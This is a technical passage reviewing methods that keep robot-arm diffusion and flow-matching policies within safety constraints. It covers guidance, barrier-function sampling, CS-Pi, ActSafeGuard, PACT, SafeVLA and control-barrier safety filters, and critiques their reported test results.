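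Guidance acts during sampling. It needs a cost L that rises as the arm gets closer to the cup, and it adds a push down the slope of that cost to every step of the flow policy:

x ← x + v/N − s·∇L(â), with â = x + (1 − t)·v

Here x is the partly generated chunk, v is the network's output, N is the number of steps and s sets the strength of the push. The estimate â is the chunk the computer would get by going straight from the current step to the end. Because L is a soft penalty, this update does not rule out a collision.

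### When the average route goes through the cup

Guidance has to use an estimate because x is mostly noise for much of the process, and a noisy chunk's distance from the cup is meaningless. The estimate â is the average of all the finished chunks x could still become. This average can be a chunk the policy would never produce.

Suppose the cup's center is at y = 0 and the policy will pass it 10 cm to the left with 60% probability or 10 cm to the right with 40%. The cost is (6 − |y|)² within 6 cm of the center and zero elsewhere, so neither route needs correction. But the average route passes 2 cm left of the center, where the cost is 16, so guidance pushes the chunk left. If the two routes were equally likely, the average would pass through the center, where the cost has no defined slope.

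Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as swapping two operations. The correct push is approximately the average of the gradients, E[∇L(a)], but guidance uses the gradient at the average, ∇L(E[a]). The two are equal if the cost L is quadratic over the possible chunks. Otherwise, the error can grow with the spread of those chunks and with how abruptly L's curvature changes. Making L steeper to imitate a hard constraint therefore makes the estimate less reliable, so engineers cannot fix guidance that way.

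The same problem affects arms in open space, because a seven-jointed arm can hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in different positions. Bhattacharya and colleagues found two postures that put the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same point. Averaging the two postures' joint angles moved the gripper 31 cm away.

How often this happens depends on the policy and the scene. Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that trained policies often keep to a single route, in which case the average is a sensible chunk. In a simulated task where a point moves across a plane, 98% to 100% of guided rollouts reached the goal safely in three scenes where one safe corridor dominated. Only 15% and 7% did so in two scenes where the only way through was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used. A test with a single obstacle layout could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well guidance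 works.

### Guidance for two arms

The estimate is more reliable late in the process, because little noise is left. *SafeBimanual* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies guidance only in the last few denoising steps, for robots with two arms. It uses five penalties, for collisions between held objects, misaligned objects, a gripper poking an object, two grippers pulling an object apart, and grippers hitting each other. The penalty for pulling, for example, is the squared change in the distance between the gripper tips since the grasp. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, uses an image of the scene to select which penalties apply at each stage of the task.

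The simulated test covered eight tasks, with 100 rollouts per task for each of three base policies. A rollout counted as a success only if it involved no unsafe behavior.

| Base policy | Safe success, without → with guidance | Unsafe rollouts, without → with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 20.7% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 20.9% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 53.9% → 67.3% | 35.3% → 19.1% |
| RDT-1b | 36.4% → 48.9% | 50.8% → 35.3% |

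Both measures improved in all 24 combinations of policy and task, which makes a real effect very likely. The average gain in safe success is 13.7 percentage points. (The paper's text also gives a starting average of 39.6%, which would make the gain 11.1 points, but the starting results for the three policies average 37.0%.) Even with guidance, a quarter of rollouts were unsafe, and that count includes only the five kinds of event that the costs target, so it would miss an elbow hitting the table.

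Much of the improvement depends on GPT-4o choosing the right costs. In a smaller test on the same tasks, Deng and colleagues kept all five costs on all the time. Only 19.4% of rollouts succeeded safely and 42.5% were unsafe, about the same as with no guidance. A tester should therefore log which costs GPT-4o chose at each stage, because either a wrong choice or weak guidance can cause the same collision.

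On a physical humanoid, the Galaxea R1, guidance raised success by 32.5 percentage points and reduced unsafe interactions by 30.0 points, averaged over four tasks such as pouring water and passing a banana from hand to hand. These gains are larger than the simulated ones, but a reader needs the trial counts for each task to judge how much could be chance. The criteria also need numerical limits, since wiping a bowl counts as a success only if the robot uses no "excessive force", which a tester cannot judge reliably from video.

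### Barrier conditions inside the denoising steps

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the soft push with a condition that must hold at every denoising step. The condition comes from control barrier functions (CBFs), which limit how fast a safety margin may shrink. Engineers normally apply a CBF to a robot's motion through time, but SafeDiffuser applies it to changes in the planned path between denoising steps. At each step, the network computes a change to every point on the path, and a small optimization replaces it with the closest change that satisfies the condition. A point inside an obstacle must move outward and cannot go back in once it is outside.

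Enforcing the safety condition while a path is being generated can trap points on the wrong side of an obstacle. The path starts as noise, so its points are scattered, and a point on the wrong side cannot cross later. It stays pressed against the obstacle's edge while its neighbors settle on the other side. Every point is then safe, but the path jumps across the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. They offer two variants that loosen the condition at first and tighten it as the noise disappears.

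SafeDiffuser tests its method only in simulation. In a maze, the method's three versions satisfied the constraints to within rounding error, but the task score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8, and each denoising step took 0.11 seconds instead of 0.007. On a robot arm constrained by joint limits, the reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93. Neither test shows how well the method works when an arm has to reach between obstacles.

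*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) avoids most traps by applying the constraint later. It first generates a complete path with no constraint, usually in one step, and then corrects that path under a barrier condition. By then, the points already lie in order along a route. In 100 maze trials per method, the three versions of SafeDiffuser had traps in 69% to 100% of trials, and SafeFlowMatcher had none.

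The trap rates probably exaggerate the difference. Yang and colleagues counted a trap whenever two neighboring points were farther apart than a threshold they chose. The version of SafeDiffuser with a trap in every trial still scored 1.44, compared with 1.57 for the unconstrained diffusion planner and 1.63 for SafeFlowMatcher.

They also report that SafeFlowMatcher is 50 times faster than SafeDiffuser, at 0.023 seconds per path compared with 1.208. But SafeFlowMatcher took 4 correction steps in that comparison, while SafeDiffuser took 256 denoising steps. With 256 correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher needed 1.209 seconds. Each step takes about as long in both methods, so SafeFlowMatcher is faster because it works with fewer steps. In simulated block stacking, both methods kept to the constraint, and SafeFlowMatcher scored 0.76 to SafeDiffuser's 0.72.

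A third approach starts with a constraint loose enough for pure noise to satisfy. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, write the constraint as h(x) ≥ 0 and enforce

h(x) + ε ≥ 0

where ε shrinks to zero by the last step. If the initial noise has h = −2, then ε starts at about 2. Halfway through, on a linear schedule, h may be no lower than about −1, and at the end it must be at least 0. At each step, the computer adds the smallest correction that keeps the chunk inside this narrowing region. Much of the correction can then happen early, before the policy has settled the details of the motion.

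Gadginmath and colleagues prove that if their condition holds at every step, the finished chunk satisfies the constraint for any noise and any shape of safe set. But the software solves a linear approximation of that condition, and they give no bound on the errors that can build up. They saw no violations in their experiments, but a tester should still check every finished chunk against the original constraint, which takes almost no time.

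Their robot experiment used the diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues on the simulated T-shaped block. The constraint concerned smoothness:

(1/15) × Σ ‖a(s+1) − 2a(s) + a(s−1)‖² ≤ 1.5

Here a(s) is the s-th waypoint in a chunk, and each term is zero if the arm keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. Over 100 episodes, the base policy broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and a faster version with ten denoising steps broke it 19 times. The constrained policy never broke it. The mean reward was 0.92 with and without the constraint, but the constraint increased the time to generate a chunk from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

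This is a good result on a fairly easy constraint, since an arm can push a block smoothly without changing its route. The limit also applies to the average over each chunk, so one sharp turn can pass if the rest is straight. It does not cover the join between two chunks. Avoiding collisions would be harder, and Gadginmath and colleagues note that it would require a model of how the policy's actions move the robot.

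### CS-Pi's loop

Bhattacharya and colleagues designed CS-Pi to combine the speed of projection with the plausibility of rejection. It works in a loop:

1. Draw a chunk a from the policy.
2. Find the nearest safe chunk c, and measure the distance δ = ‖a − c‖.
3. If δ is almost zero, execute a.
4. Otherwise compute n = k/(k + δ), mix c with fresh noise to get x = n·c + (1 − n)·noise, run the policy from time n to the end, and return to step 2 with the new chunk.

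The mixture has the same form as those used to train the network, so the network can turn it into a finished chunk. The setting k determines how much noise goes in. With k = 50 and δ = 5, n is 50/55, or 0.91, so the mixture is 91% safe chunk and 9% noise, and the new chunk will probably resemble c. With δ = 50, n is 0.5, and half the mixture is noise, so the policy can produce a different route. The loop becomes rejection when k is very small and projection when k is very large.

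If no draw is safe after a set number of rounds (five for both the shelf and the real arm), the computer projects the last draw and executes the result. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the distribution of the next draw in a single round under idealized assumptions, but do not prove that the loop converges.

For a soft cost, such as a preference for a vertical gripper, step 2 instead finds a chunk that balances lowering the cost against staying near a. In a simulated reaching task, CS-Pi met both the position and orientation targets in 65.6% of rollouts, compared with 6.7% for the best guidance setting. The gripper moved as smoothly as under the base policy, but peak joint acceleration was about 14 times as high, which a test that recorded only the gripper would have missed.

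### CS-Pi against the other samplers

The main comparison has three parts. The point in the plane was tested in six scenes, with 200 rollouts per method in each. The shelf test from the first section used five obstacle arrangements, with 30 tasks in each. The real Franka arm had to move the apple past the cup. One of the baselines, Trust Sampling, is a form of guidance that applies several pushes per step and stops when the estimate looks unreliable.

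| Method | Plane: safe success | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: collisions | Franka: safe successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.2% | 3.3% | 80.0% | 2 |
| Guidance | 67.2% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 5 |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9% | 53.3% | 12.0% | 4 |
| Rejection | 79.4% | 34.7% | 38.7% | not tested |
| Projection | 99.8% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 8 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0% | 13.3% | 19.3% | not tested |
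| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2% | 44.7% | 8.0% | not tested |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 11 |

Three methods are almost perfect in the plane, where any detour that reaches the goal is acceptable. On the shelf, the arm has to avoid the obstacles and still grasp a 4 cm cube, and the same methods' scores range from 13.3% to 81.3%. Projection rarely hit anything, but it often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. CS-Pi reached the cube in 84.7% of rollouts, more often than the base policy. An obstacle test that demands little skill is therefore a poor predictor of how a method will perform in manipulation.

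The CS-Pi team ran all the baselines themselves, as Yang and colleagues did for SafeFlowMatcher. The two teams got conflicting results for the barrier methods in the plane. Yang and colleagues found that SafeFlowMatcher produced better maze paths than SafeDiffuser, while in the table SafeDiffuser is perfect and SafeFlowMatcher fails more than half the time. The policies and scenes differed, so both results may be correct. But a baseline's score depends on who sets it up and for which task, so the 13.3% for SafeDiffuser on the shelf does not establish how the method performs in general.

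The shelf result for CS-Pi is probably a little high as well. Four further runs with the same k gave 78.7%, 76.0%, 78.0% and 70.7%, an average of 75.8%, which is still about 20 points above projection. CS-Pi's score also depends partly on a final projection, which the baselines did not have. Without it, CS-Pi scored 74.0%. In a separate test with 16 spheres around the arm, removing the final projection lowered safe success from 91.8% to 69.9%, not far above the 62.1% for plain projection.

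The reason the loop helps is less clear. The policy probably repairs the projected chunk, restoring a motion that can still grasp the cube. On the shelf, the first δ averaged only 0.29, so with k = 50 the mixture contained about 0.6% noise, which is almost certainly too little to send the arm around the other side of an obstacle. Setting k to 1 raised the noise to about 19%, and safe success fell to 66.7%.

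The Franka results are weaker evidence, since CS-Pi's lead over projection, 11 successes to 8 in 20 trials each, could easily be chance. CS-Pi succeeded in 6 of 10 trials in one layout and 5 of 10 in the other, while projection succeeded in 4 of 10 in both. The logs are more informative than these totals. In 73.9% of the chunks CS-Pi generated, the policy's first draw was safe, and the arm executed it unchanged. The loop found a safe draw for another 21.2%. The remaining 4.8%, which occurred in 15 of the 20 trials, needed the final projection.

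Those last chunks were not strictly "safe by projection". The solver is approximate, and the planned motion still overlapped an obstacle by a median of 9.7 mm. The arm also lagged about 50 mm behind its commands, so even a plan with no overlap could end in contact. A tester therefore has to score the arm's measured motion rather than the planned chunk.

These tests all used static scenes, and a vision system estimated the obstacle positions once per rollout. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) tested a related method with moving obstacles. They guide the denoising with barrier functions, and a model predictive controller, which optimizes the next stretch of motion, refines the path at every denoising step. They report better safety and task success than their baselines on a simulated Franka, in one static setting and three with moving obstacles. They also ran the method on a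 physical Franka.

### Plausibility, a blocked route and latency

Any test of these methods should measure plausibility as well as safe success, but the mean alone can mislead. On the shelf task, CS-Pi's chunks had a higher mean log-likelihood than the base policy's own (17.96 compared with 15.02) but a slightly lower median (9.68 compared with 10.00), because a few extreme chunks dominate the means. A tester should therefore report the median and the spread. The base policy's value should be treated as a target rather than a score to beat, because a sampler that always returned the most likely safe chunk would score higher than the base policy while discarding most of its variety.

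Plausibility alone also does not predict success. On the Franka, guidance produced the most plausible chunks of any method but succeeded safely in only 5 of 20 trials. The difference in plausibility between CS-Pi and projection was smaller than the stated uncertainties.

The second requirement is a scene where an obstacle blocks the policy's preferred route but leaves another open. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a minimal version in which a policy generated points in two equally likely clusters and a disk covered the left one. Of 500 draws, 241 started in the blocked cluster. Every method returned a safe point every time, so a safety rate would have shown no difference between them. But rejection moved 92.5% of the blocked draws to the open cluster and CS-Pi moved 85.9%, while projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher with its published settings moved none. Those three left the points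 near the blocked cluster, in places the policy would hardly ever generate.

To test whether a safety method can make an arm change route, a tester can place the obstacle on the route that the base policy samples most often and check that the other route is physically possible. If every sample takes the same route, a failure is weak evidence about the safety method. The test should use the settings planned for deployment, since a value of k that works well on a shelf may add too little noise for a change of route. A control scene with the obstacle away from both routes is also useful, because one setting of SafeFlowMatcher moved most of the blocked samples but also moved points to one side when nothing was in the way.

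Latency has to be measured in seconds on the robot's own computer. Papers often count network calls, but that count leaves out the time CS-Pi spends finding the nearest safe chunk. CS-Pi made 271 calls per shelf rollout, compared with 240 for the base policy, but its rollouts took 76.0 seconds, compared with 4.6. Rollouts took 49.0 seconds with projection and more than 160 with either SafeDiffuser or SafeFlowMatcher.

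On the Franka, the average time per step rose from 0.069 to 0.143 seconds. Most of CS-Pi's 1,879 chunks needed one pass through the loop, but 116 used all five because their first draws kept breaking the constraint. The longest delays therefore tend to come when the arm is already close to an obstacle.

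## Testing policies trained to respect constraints

The samplers in the previous section leave the network unchanged, so they have to correct the same mistakes on every run. Further training can change the network's weights so that it generates fewer unsafe actions. Some training methods also keep a safeguard running while the robot acts. Others rely on the weights alone, so a policy that does very well on average can still hit the cup on its next attempt.

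### Cutting each step short at the limit

ActSafeGuard, which Ma and colleagues tested with the joint limits described earlier, puts a safeguard inside the flow-matching sampler. At each sampling step, the network proposes a change d to the partly generated chunk x. The computer works out how far x can move in that direction before it reaches a limit, and shortens the step if necessary:

x ← x + s·d, with s = min(1, α)

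α is the multiple of d that just reaches the nearest limit. Suppose one joint is at 0.9 radians, its limit is 1.0, and the network proposes to move it by 0.2. Then α is 0.5, and under angle limits the computer halves the proposed changes to all twelve arm joints for that action. If the initial noise is inside the safe set, every later step stays inside, so the finished chunk satisfies the constraint. This is a hard constraint on the commands, but an arm that lags behind its commands can still violate it.

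The same safeguard runs during training. Ordinary flow matching trains the network's own step to match the step toward the demonstrated chunk. ActSafeGuard trains the shortened step to match it, by minimizing

‖s·d − (a − z)/N‖²

where a is the demonstrated chunk, z is the initial noise and N is the number of steps. When a limit has cut a step short, making d longer changes nothing, because the computer cuts it at the same place. Only a change of direction moves the end point, and it moves it along the limit. The gradient therefore teaches the network to turn its steps instead of pushing harder against the limit.

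An engineer has to supply the limits in a form that lets the computer find where a straight line crosses them. This is easy for limits on joint angles and speeds, but much harder when the arm must avoid a cup, because the joint angles at which the arm touches the cup form a complicated shape.

The main test used four simulated tasks from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots: lifting a pot, placing a shoe, hanging a mug and placing an empty cup. Each policy trained on 300 demonstrations per task and made 100 attempts at each task. The base policies were π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict video during training. The baselines were projection at every sampling step, truncation (clipping the finished chunk to the limits) and GaugeFlow, which trains the policy in a transformed space where every action is safe. The table shows successes out of 400 attempts.

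| Method | π0.5, angle limits | π0.5, angle and speed limits | Fast-WAM, angle limits | Fast-WAM, angle and speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no limits enforced | 301 | 301 | 333 | 333 |
| Projection | 299 | 305 | 305 | 302 |
| Truncation | 309 | 307 | 318 | 327 |
| GaugeFlow | 300 | not applicable | 309 | not applicable |
| ActSafeGuard | 321 | 326 | 328 | 332 |

(The paper's detailed results swap the two Fast-WAM columns for every method except GaugeFlow, which changes no method's total by more than nine.)

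All the constrained methods kept every step within the limits, so only task success separates them. ActSafeGuard had the highest success rate among them in all four columns, but it led truncation by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Luck in training could account for part of that lead, since results differed by as much as 6 points when Fan and colleagues repeated one training procedure three times. The comparison with the base policy probably understates ActSafeGuard's benefit, because an unknown number of the base policy's successful runs broke a limit.

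The limits came from the extremes in the demonstrations, so the policy could stay within them using only strategies the demonstrators had used. A single outlier can also make such a limit meaningless. In the shoe task, the speed limit for one joint is 3.98 radians per step, more than half a turn, while the limits for the other eleven are between 0.02 and 0.33. A perfect safety rate is therefore weak evidence that this joint moved at a safe speed.

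On the shoe task, success fell from 98% to 3% when training treated the scaling factor s as a constant, which gave the network no signal to turn its steps. Truncation, which enforces limits only at run time, still succeeded in 90% of rollouts on the same task with the same limits, so run-time enforcement alone does not explain the failure. The version with constant s did worse because its training rewarded longer steps that the safeguard then cut off. On the cup task, the same change lowered success only from 97% to 95%.

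There is little evidence from physical robots. On a two-armed ALOHA robot, ActSafeGuard and the base policy each put a cube into a paper cup in 5 of 5 attempts. In a second task, the arm used a magnet to guide a ball along an L-shaped track. ActSafeGuard succeeded in 5 of 5 attempts and stayed inside the permitted corridor, while the base policy succeeded in 4 of 5 and left the corridor.

### An oracle that only says feasible or infeasible

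Collision-checking software can detect whether an arm in a given posture touches anything, even when nobody can write the set of safe postures as a formula. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts ActSafeGuard to obstacles by using an oracle, a program that receives a posture and returns only "feasible" or "infeasible".

The computer checks evenly spaced points along a proposed step to find where it leaves the safe set. If a point is infeasible, the computer repeatedly halves the gap between it and the last feasible point to locate a point on the boundary. Training also requires the boundary's orientation, so that the network can learn to move along the boundary. To estimate this orientation, the computer tests pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary point. Each pair with one feasible and one infeasible member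 gives a rough estimate, and the computer averages these estimates.

The test was a single simulated task in which one arm moved a bottle past another bottle. The policies learned from 150 demonstrations that already avoided the obstacle, and each made 30 attempts.

| Version of π0.5 | Successes out of 30 | Steps within the constraints | Seconds per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13 | 78.25% | 0.071 |
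| Base policy, sampling started near the current posture | 0 | 94.12% | 0.076 |
| Safeguard, no boundary signal in training | 8 | 100% | 1.808 |
| Safeguard, with boundary signal | 11 | 100% | 1.345 |

The 100% constraint satisfaction is an absolute rate, so all 11 successes were safe by this measure. The paper does not report how many of the base policy's 13 successes were safe, so it is unclear which policy had the higher safe success rate. With 30 attempts each, the differences between 8, 11 and 13 successes could all be due to chance. The results support the claim that the safeguard enforces the constraint, but there were too few attempts to show that it preserves task performance.

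The guarantee is also weaker than the one for joint limits. Checking separate points can miss a thin obstacle between two of them, and the oracle checks planned postures but not the motion between them. The oracle also used exact object positions from the simulator, which a physical robot would have to estimate. The test included no physical robot, and at 1.3 seconds per chunk the method would be too slow for an arm working near a moving person. A tester who repeats the test should detect collisions with something other than the oracle.

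### Moving guidance into the weights

PACT removes the run-time computation altogether. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start from a trained diffusion or flow policy and aim for a new one that stays as close to it as possible while lowering a safety cost c. For a fixed penalty weight λ, the ideal new policy is

p_new(a | o) ∝ p(a | o) × exp(−λ·c(a))

Suppose the base policy passes a cup on the left in 60% of draws, with a cost of 2, and on the right in 40%, with no cost. With λ = 1, PACT multiplies the left route's share by 0.135. After rescaling, the new policy goes left in 17% of draws and right in 83%. PACT therefore encourages the robot to respect the constraint but doesn't prevent it from taking the left route.

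PACT first runs the policy in practice scenes, without demonstrations or a reward for finishing the task. It then adds noise to the chunks the policy generated and shifts the old network's prediction of that noise by the gradient of the cost. The new network learns to reproduce the shifted prediction, which builds the guidance from the previous section into its weights. The shift relies on the same estimate of the finished chunk, but PACT uses this estimate only in the last 3% of the denoising schedule, where it is more reliable.

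The cost function has to be differentiable, and computing it requires the positions of the objects. The simulator supplied these positions, but measuring them on the physical robot required an extra depth camera and several vision models. The finished policy doesn't need the extra camera or these models. In simulation, training still worked with position errors of about 2 cm.

Wu and colleagues had to tighten the constraint in stages, adding a fraction of the full penalty in each training round. When they applied the full penalty from the start, success fell almost to zero on both tasks they show, because the policy drifted into situations where it could no longer do the task and had no reward to guide it back. They also prove that no round raises the average cost, but the proof compares the old and new policies in the situations that the old one visits, and the new one will visit others.

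The simulated test covered seven two-arm tasks from RoboTwin. A rollout counted as safe if the gripper did not poke an object, no object fell more than 5 cm, and no unsupported object tipped past 60°. These events differ from the costs used in training, so the test measures more than the policy's ability to lower its training penalty.

| Base policy | Success, before → after PACT | Safe rollouts, before → after PACT |
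|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% → 73% | 41% → 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% → 43% | 32% → 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% → 79% | 36% → 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% → 81% | 37% → 62% |

Both measures improved for every policy on every task. The size of each gain is less certain because the paper gives the number of test rollouts per task only as "multiple". Even after training, 35% to 59% of rollouts were unsafe. The paper doesn't report safe success.

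On the physical robot, two arms made a pouring motion with a capped bottle, pressed a nail into putty, moved an egg to a tray and placed a heat sink on a graphics card. Over 25 trials per task, the average share of safe trials rose by 36.0 percentage points, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Average task progress rose by 36.8 points, but this is not the increase in completed tasks, because progress includes partial credit, such as one point of three for grasping the egg. People scored both safety and progress, and they should not know which policy they are scoring.

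PACT's headline result is that it reduced violations by 31.0% on average and improved task success by 30.7%. These figures are probably absolute changes in percentage points that combine simulation and physical robot results, but the paper does not show the calculation. They lie between the average gains in simulation (about 21 points for safety and 23 for success) and the larger gains on the physical robot. They cannot both be relative changes, because success in simulation rose by more than 40% in relative terms for every base policy. The separate figures for simulation and the physical robot are therefore better to cite.

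### A budget for violations

Some rules are easy to detect but hard to turn into a cost with a gradient, such as "do not knock a knife off the table". Reinforcement learning can handle them because it needs only a signal when a violation happens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a policy for a mobile robot by trial and error in simulated houses. Its objective is to maximize the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within a budget:

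maximize E[Σ γᵗ·r(t)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ·c(t)] ≤ b

Here r(t) is the task reward at step t, the cost c(t) is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and b is the budget. Training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and keeps adjusting λ, raising it while the average cost is over budget.

The limit applies to the average across rollouts. Ignoring the discount, a limit of one unsafe step per rollout would allow 99 safe rollouts and one in which the robot grinds against a cabinet for 100 steps. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a run-time safety layer instead, makes a related criticism that such training leaves no explicit mechanism to enforce limits when the robot acts.

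The baseline was FLaRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve task success without a safety constraint.

| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe → SafeVLA | Mean cost per rollout, FLaRe → SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% → 86.5% | 12.36 → 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% → 92.8% | 7.08 → 0.37 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% → 63.7% | 43.36 → 8.08 |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as relative changes: an 83.58% reduction in cost and a 3.85% gain in success. The sum of the three costs is 62.80 for FLaRe and 10.31 for their method, and the third task contributes more than two-thirds of FLaRe's total. The average success rates are 78% and 81%, a gain of 3 percentage points. FLaRe is also a weak baseline for safety because it was not trained to avoid violations. Compared with a version of FLaRe whose reward included a safety penalty, the reduction in cost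 is 66%.

A tester should ask what share of rollouts had no violations, because that can't be worked out from a mean cost of 8.08. The results also transfer poorly to the policies discussed here. Wu and colleagues point out that SafeVLA chooses from a discrete set of actions, while diffusion and flow policies generate continuous ones.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) designed *ShieldVLA* to avoid the constant trade-off between reward and cost. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. If it can, they train the policy only on the task, and otherwise only on safety. Averaged over five environments, ShieldVLA's cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield at run time, so it too only encourages the policy to respect the constraint and doesn't guarantee it.

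### When training is worth the trouble

The main argument for training is that a policy can learn to finish the task inside the constraint, whereas a run-time correction can leave it unable to continue. PACT provides some support for this. Wu and colleagues compared it on four simulated tasks with JM2D, which enforces constraints during sampling. On average, PACT had 71% safe rollouts and 86% success, compared with 50% and 76% for JM2D. Training can also save time when the robot acts, since PACT adds no computation to the base policy.

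The main argument against training a policy to respect constraints is that a new constraint may require new training. ActSafeGuard is a partial exception. Its safeguard takes the limits as an input, so an engineer can tighten them at any time and the guarantee will still hold. But the policy may no longer finish the task, because its network has only learned to work within the old limits. With PACT or SafeVLA, a new kind of rule has no effect until somebody trains the policy again. Ma and colleagues trained each π0.5 policy for 50,000 steps on four data-center graphics cards, so it is impractical to retrain a policy just to avoid a cup that somebody has put on the table.

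Training on a physical robot can also cause safety violations. PACT's training used 40 physical rollouts per round, starting with the unsafe base policy. A report should count violations during training as well as in the final test. *SafeDojo* (2026) aims to reduce training violations by training the policy on costs that a video model predicts for imagined rollouts, although the policy may then pick up the video model's errors.

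### Comparisons for a fair test

To find out what training contributed, a tester needs to run the same safeguard with and without it. This takes four sets of rollouts in the same layouts:

| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | How unsafe the policy was at first | What run-time enforcement achieves alone |
| Safety-trained policy | Whether the weights learned the constraint | What the two achieve together |

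None of the three studies of generative policies reports every case in the table. The ActSafeGuard and oracle studies report the base policy with the safeguard off and the trained policy with it on. PACT reports both policies without a safeguard, but does not test the base policy with PACT's cost gradients applied at run time. JM2D and truncation are useful substitutes, but they differ from the trained methods in other ways besides training.

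A safeguard may also need a different starting point for sampling. In the oracle study, that change alone reduced the base policy's successes from 13 to none. Testers therefore also need to run the base policy with the new starting point and no safeguard, so that they do not blame the safeguard for failures caused by the starting point.

The test should include constraints that were absent from training. For example, a tester could train a policy with one joint speed limit and test it with a limit 20% lower. For PACT, a tester could train without the penalty for a badly rotated gripper and then count how often the gripper is badly rotated. Changing only the scene's appearance is not enough. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA's safer behavior persisted under unfamiliar conditions, but they measured the same kinds of violation that the policy had been trained to avoid.

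Safety training can also damage skills that the safety test doesn't cover. PACT collapsed without staged tightening, which shows that the damage can be severe even on the tasks used in training. Testers should therefore compare the policy before and after safety training on tasks it could already do, using the same starting positions and including some tasks where the constraint is irrelevant. If the policy has learned several constraints in turn, they should also retest the earlier ones. Each comparison should cover several training runs, because even 1,000 rollouts of one trained policy don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

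## Testing filters that correct or slow the finished action

A safety filter acts on each finished action just before the arm executes it, so one filter can work with many policies. But its corrections can leave the arm in a posture that no demonstrator used, and published test results conflict on how much this matters.

### The smallest change that preserves a margin

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states. For a gripper near a cup, h can be the clearance between the two. The filter requires

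dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the clearance changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the cup, the clearance may shrink quickly. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all. A clearance that shrinks as fast as the condition allows follows h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt), which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. If the condition holds at every instant, an arm that starts clear of the cup never touches it.

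In one dimension, a gripper moving toward the cup at speed v has dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 10 per second and 5 cm of clearance, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 meters per second. The filter leaves a commanded speed of 0.3 meters per second unchanged but lowers 0.8 to 0.5, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. At 2 cm of clearance, the limit is 0.2 meters per second.

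The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. An arm moving at 0.5 meters per second gets its first correction 5 cm from the cup if α is 10, but 50 cm away if α is 1. A test report should therefore state both α and the form of the condition it belongs to. Software that works in discrete steps often requires h(next) ≥ α·h(now) instead, with α between 0 and 1, and in this form a higher α makes the filter more cautious. With steps of 50 milliseconds, an α of 10 per second in the first form corresponds to about 0.5 in the second.

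A real arm moves in several dimensions, so the filter solves a small optimization problem at each step. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the standard version. For a stationary obstacle and an arm that follows velocity commands, it reduces to

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h·u ≥ −α·h

where u₀ is the policy's command, u is the command the arm will execute, and ∇h points in the direction in which the clearance grows fastest. Suppose the clearance is 2 cm, α is 10, and the policy commands 0.4 meters per second toward the cup and 0.3 sideways. The filter cuts the 0.4 to 0.2 and leaves the sideways motion alone, so the arm may slide past the cup.

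If the policy commands motion straight at the cup, the command has no sideways part for the filter to keep. The arm slows and stalls in front of the cup because the filter finds the nearest safe command for the current instant and does not plan a detour.

A moving obstacle can make the arm retreat. If a hand approaches the gripper at speed w, the condition becomes v ≤ αh − w. With 2 cm of clearance and a hand moving at 0.3 meters per second, the limit on v is −0.1 meters per second, so the gripper has to back away at least that fast. Retreating may be the right response, but the demonstrations may not include that motion.

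### When the condition holds and the arm still hits something

The one-dimensional example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. An arm that follows the limit v = αh exactly has to decelerate at α²h, which is 5 meters per second squared at a clearance of 5 cm. If its motors can decelerate it at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 6.25 cm to stop from 0.5 meters per second, so it will hit the cup even though it satisfied the condition at 5 cm.

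*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) describes the general problem that a filter that checks one step at a time can approve every action and still bring the robot to a state where no available action satisfies the condition. One remedy is to include the arm's speed and braking limits in h. Another is to check the condition over a predicted stretch of motion, which requires a good model of the robot.

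In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) are unusually clear about how the working system differs from the theorem's assumptions. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from a sixth, which encloses the hazard. The theorem assumes a stationary hazard, exact positions and shapes, a safe starting state and commands that change continuously. In the working system, a depth camera supplies estimated shapes, the arm holds each command for 50 milliseconds, and the software updates the hazard's position only every fifth command. At the tested speed of 50 millimeters per second, the hazard moves 12.5 millimeters between updates.

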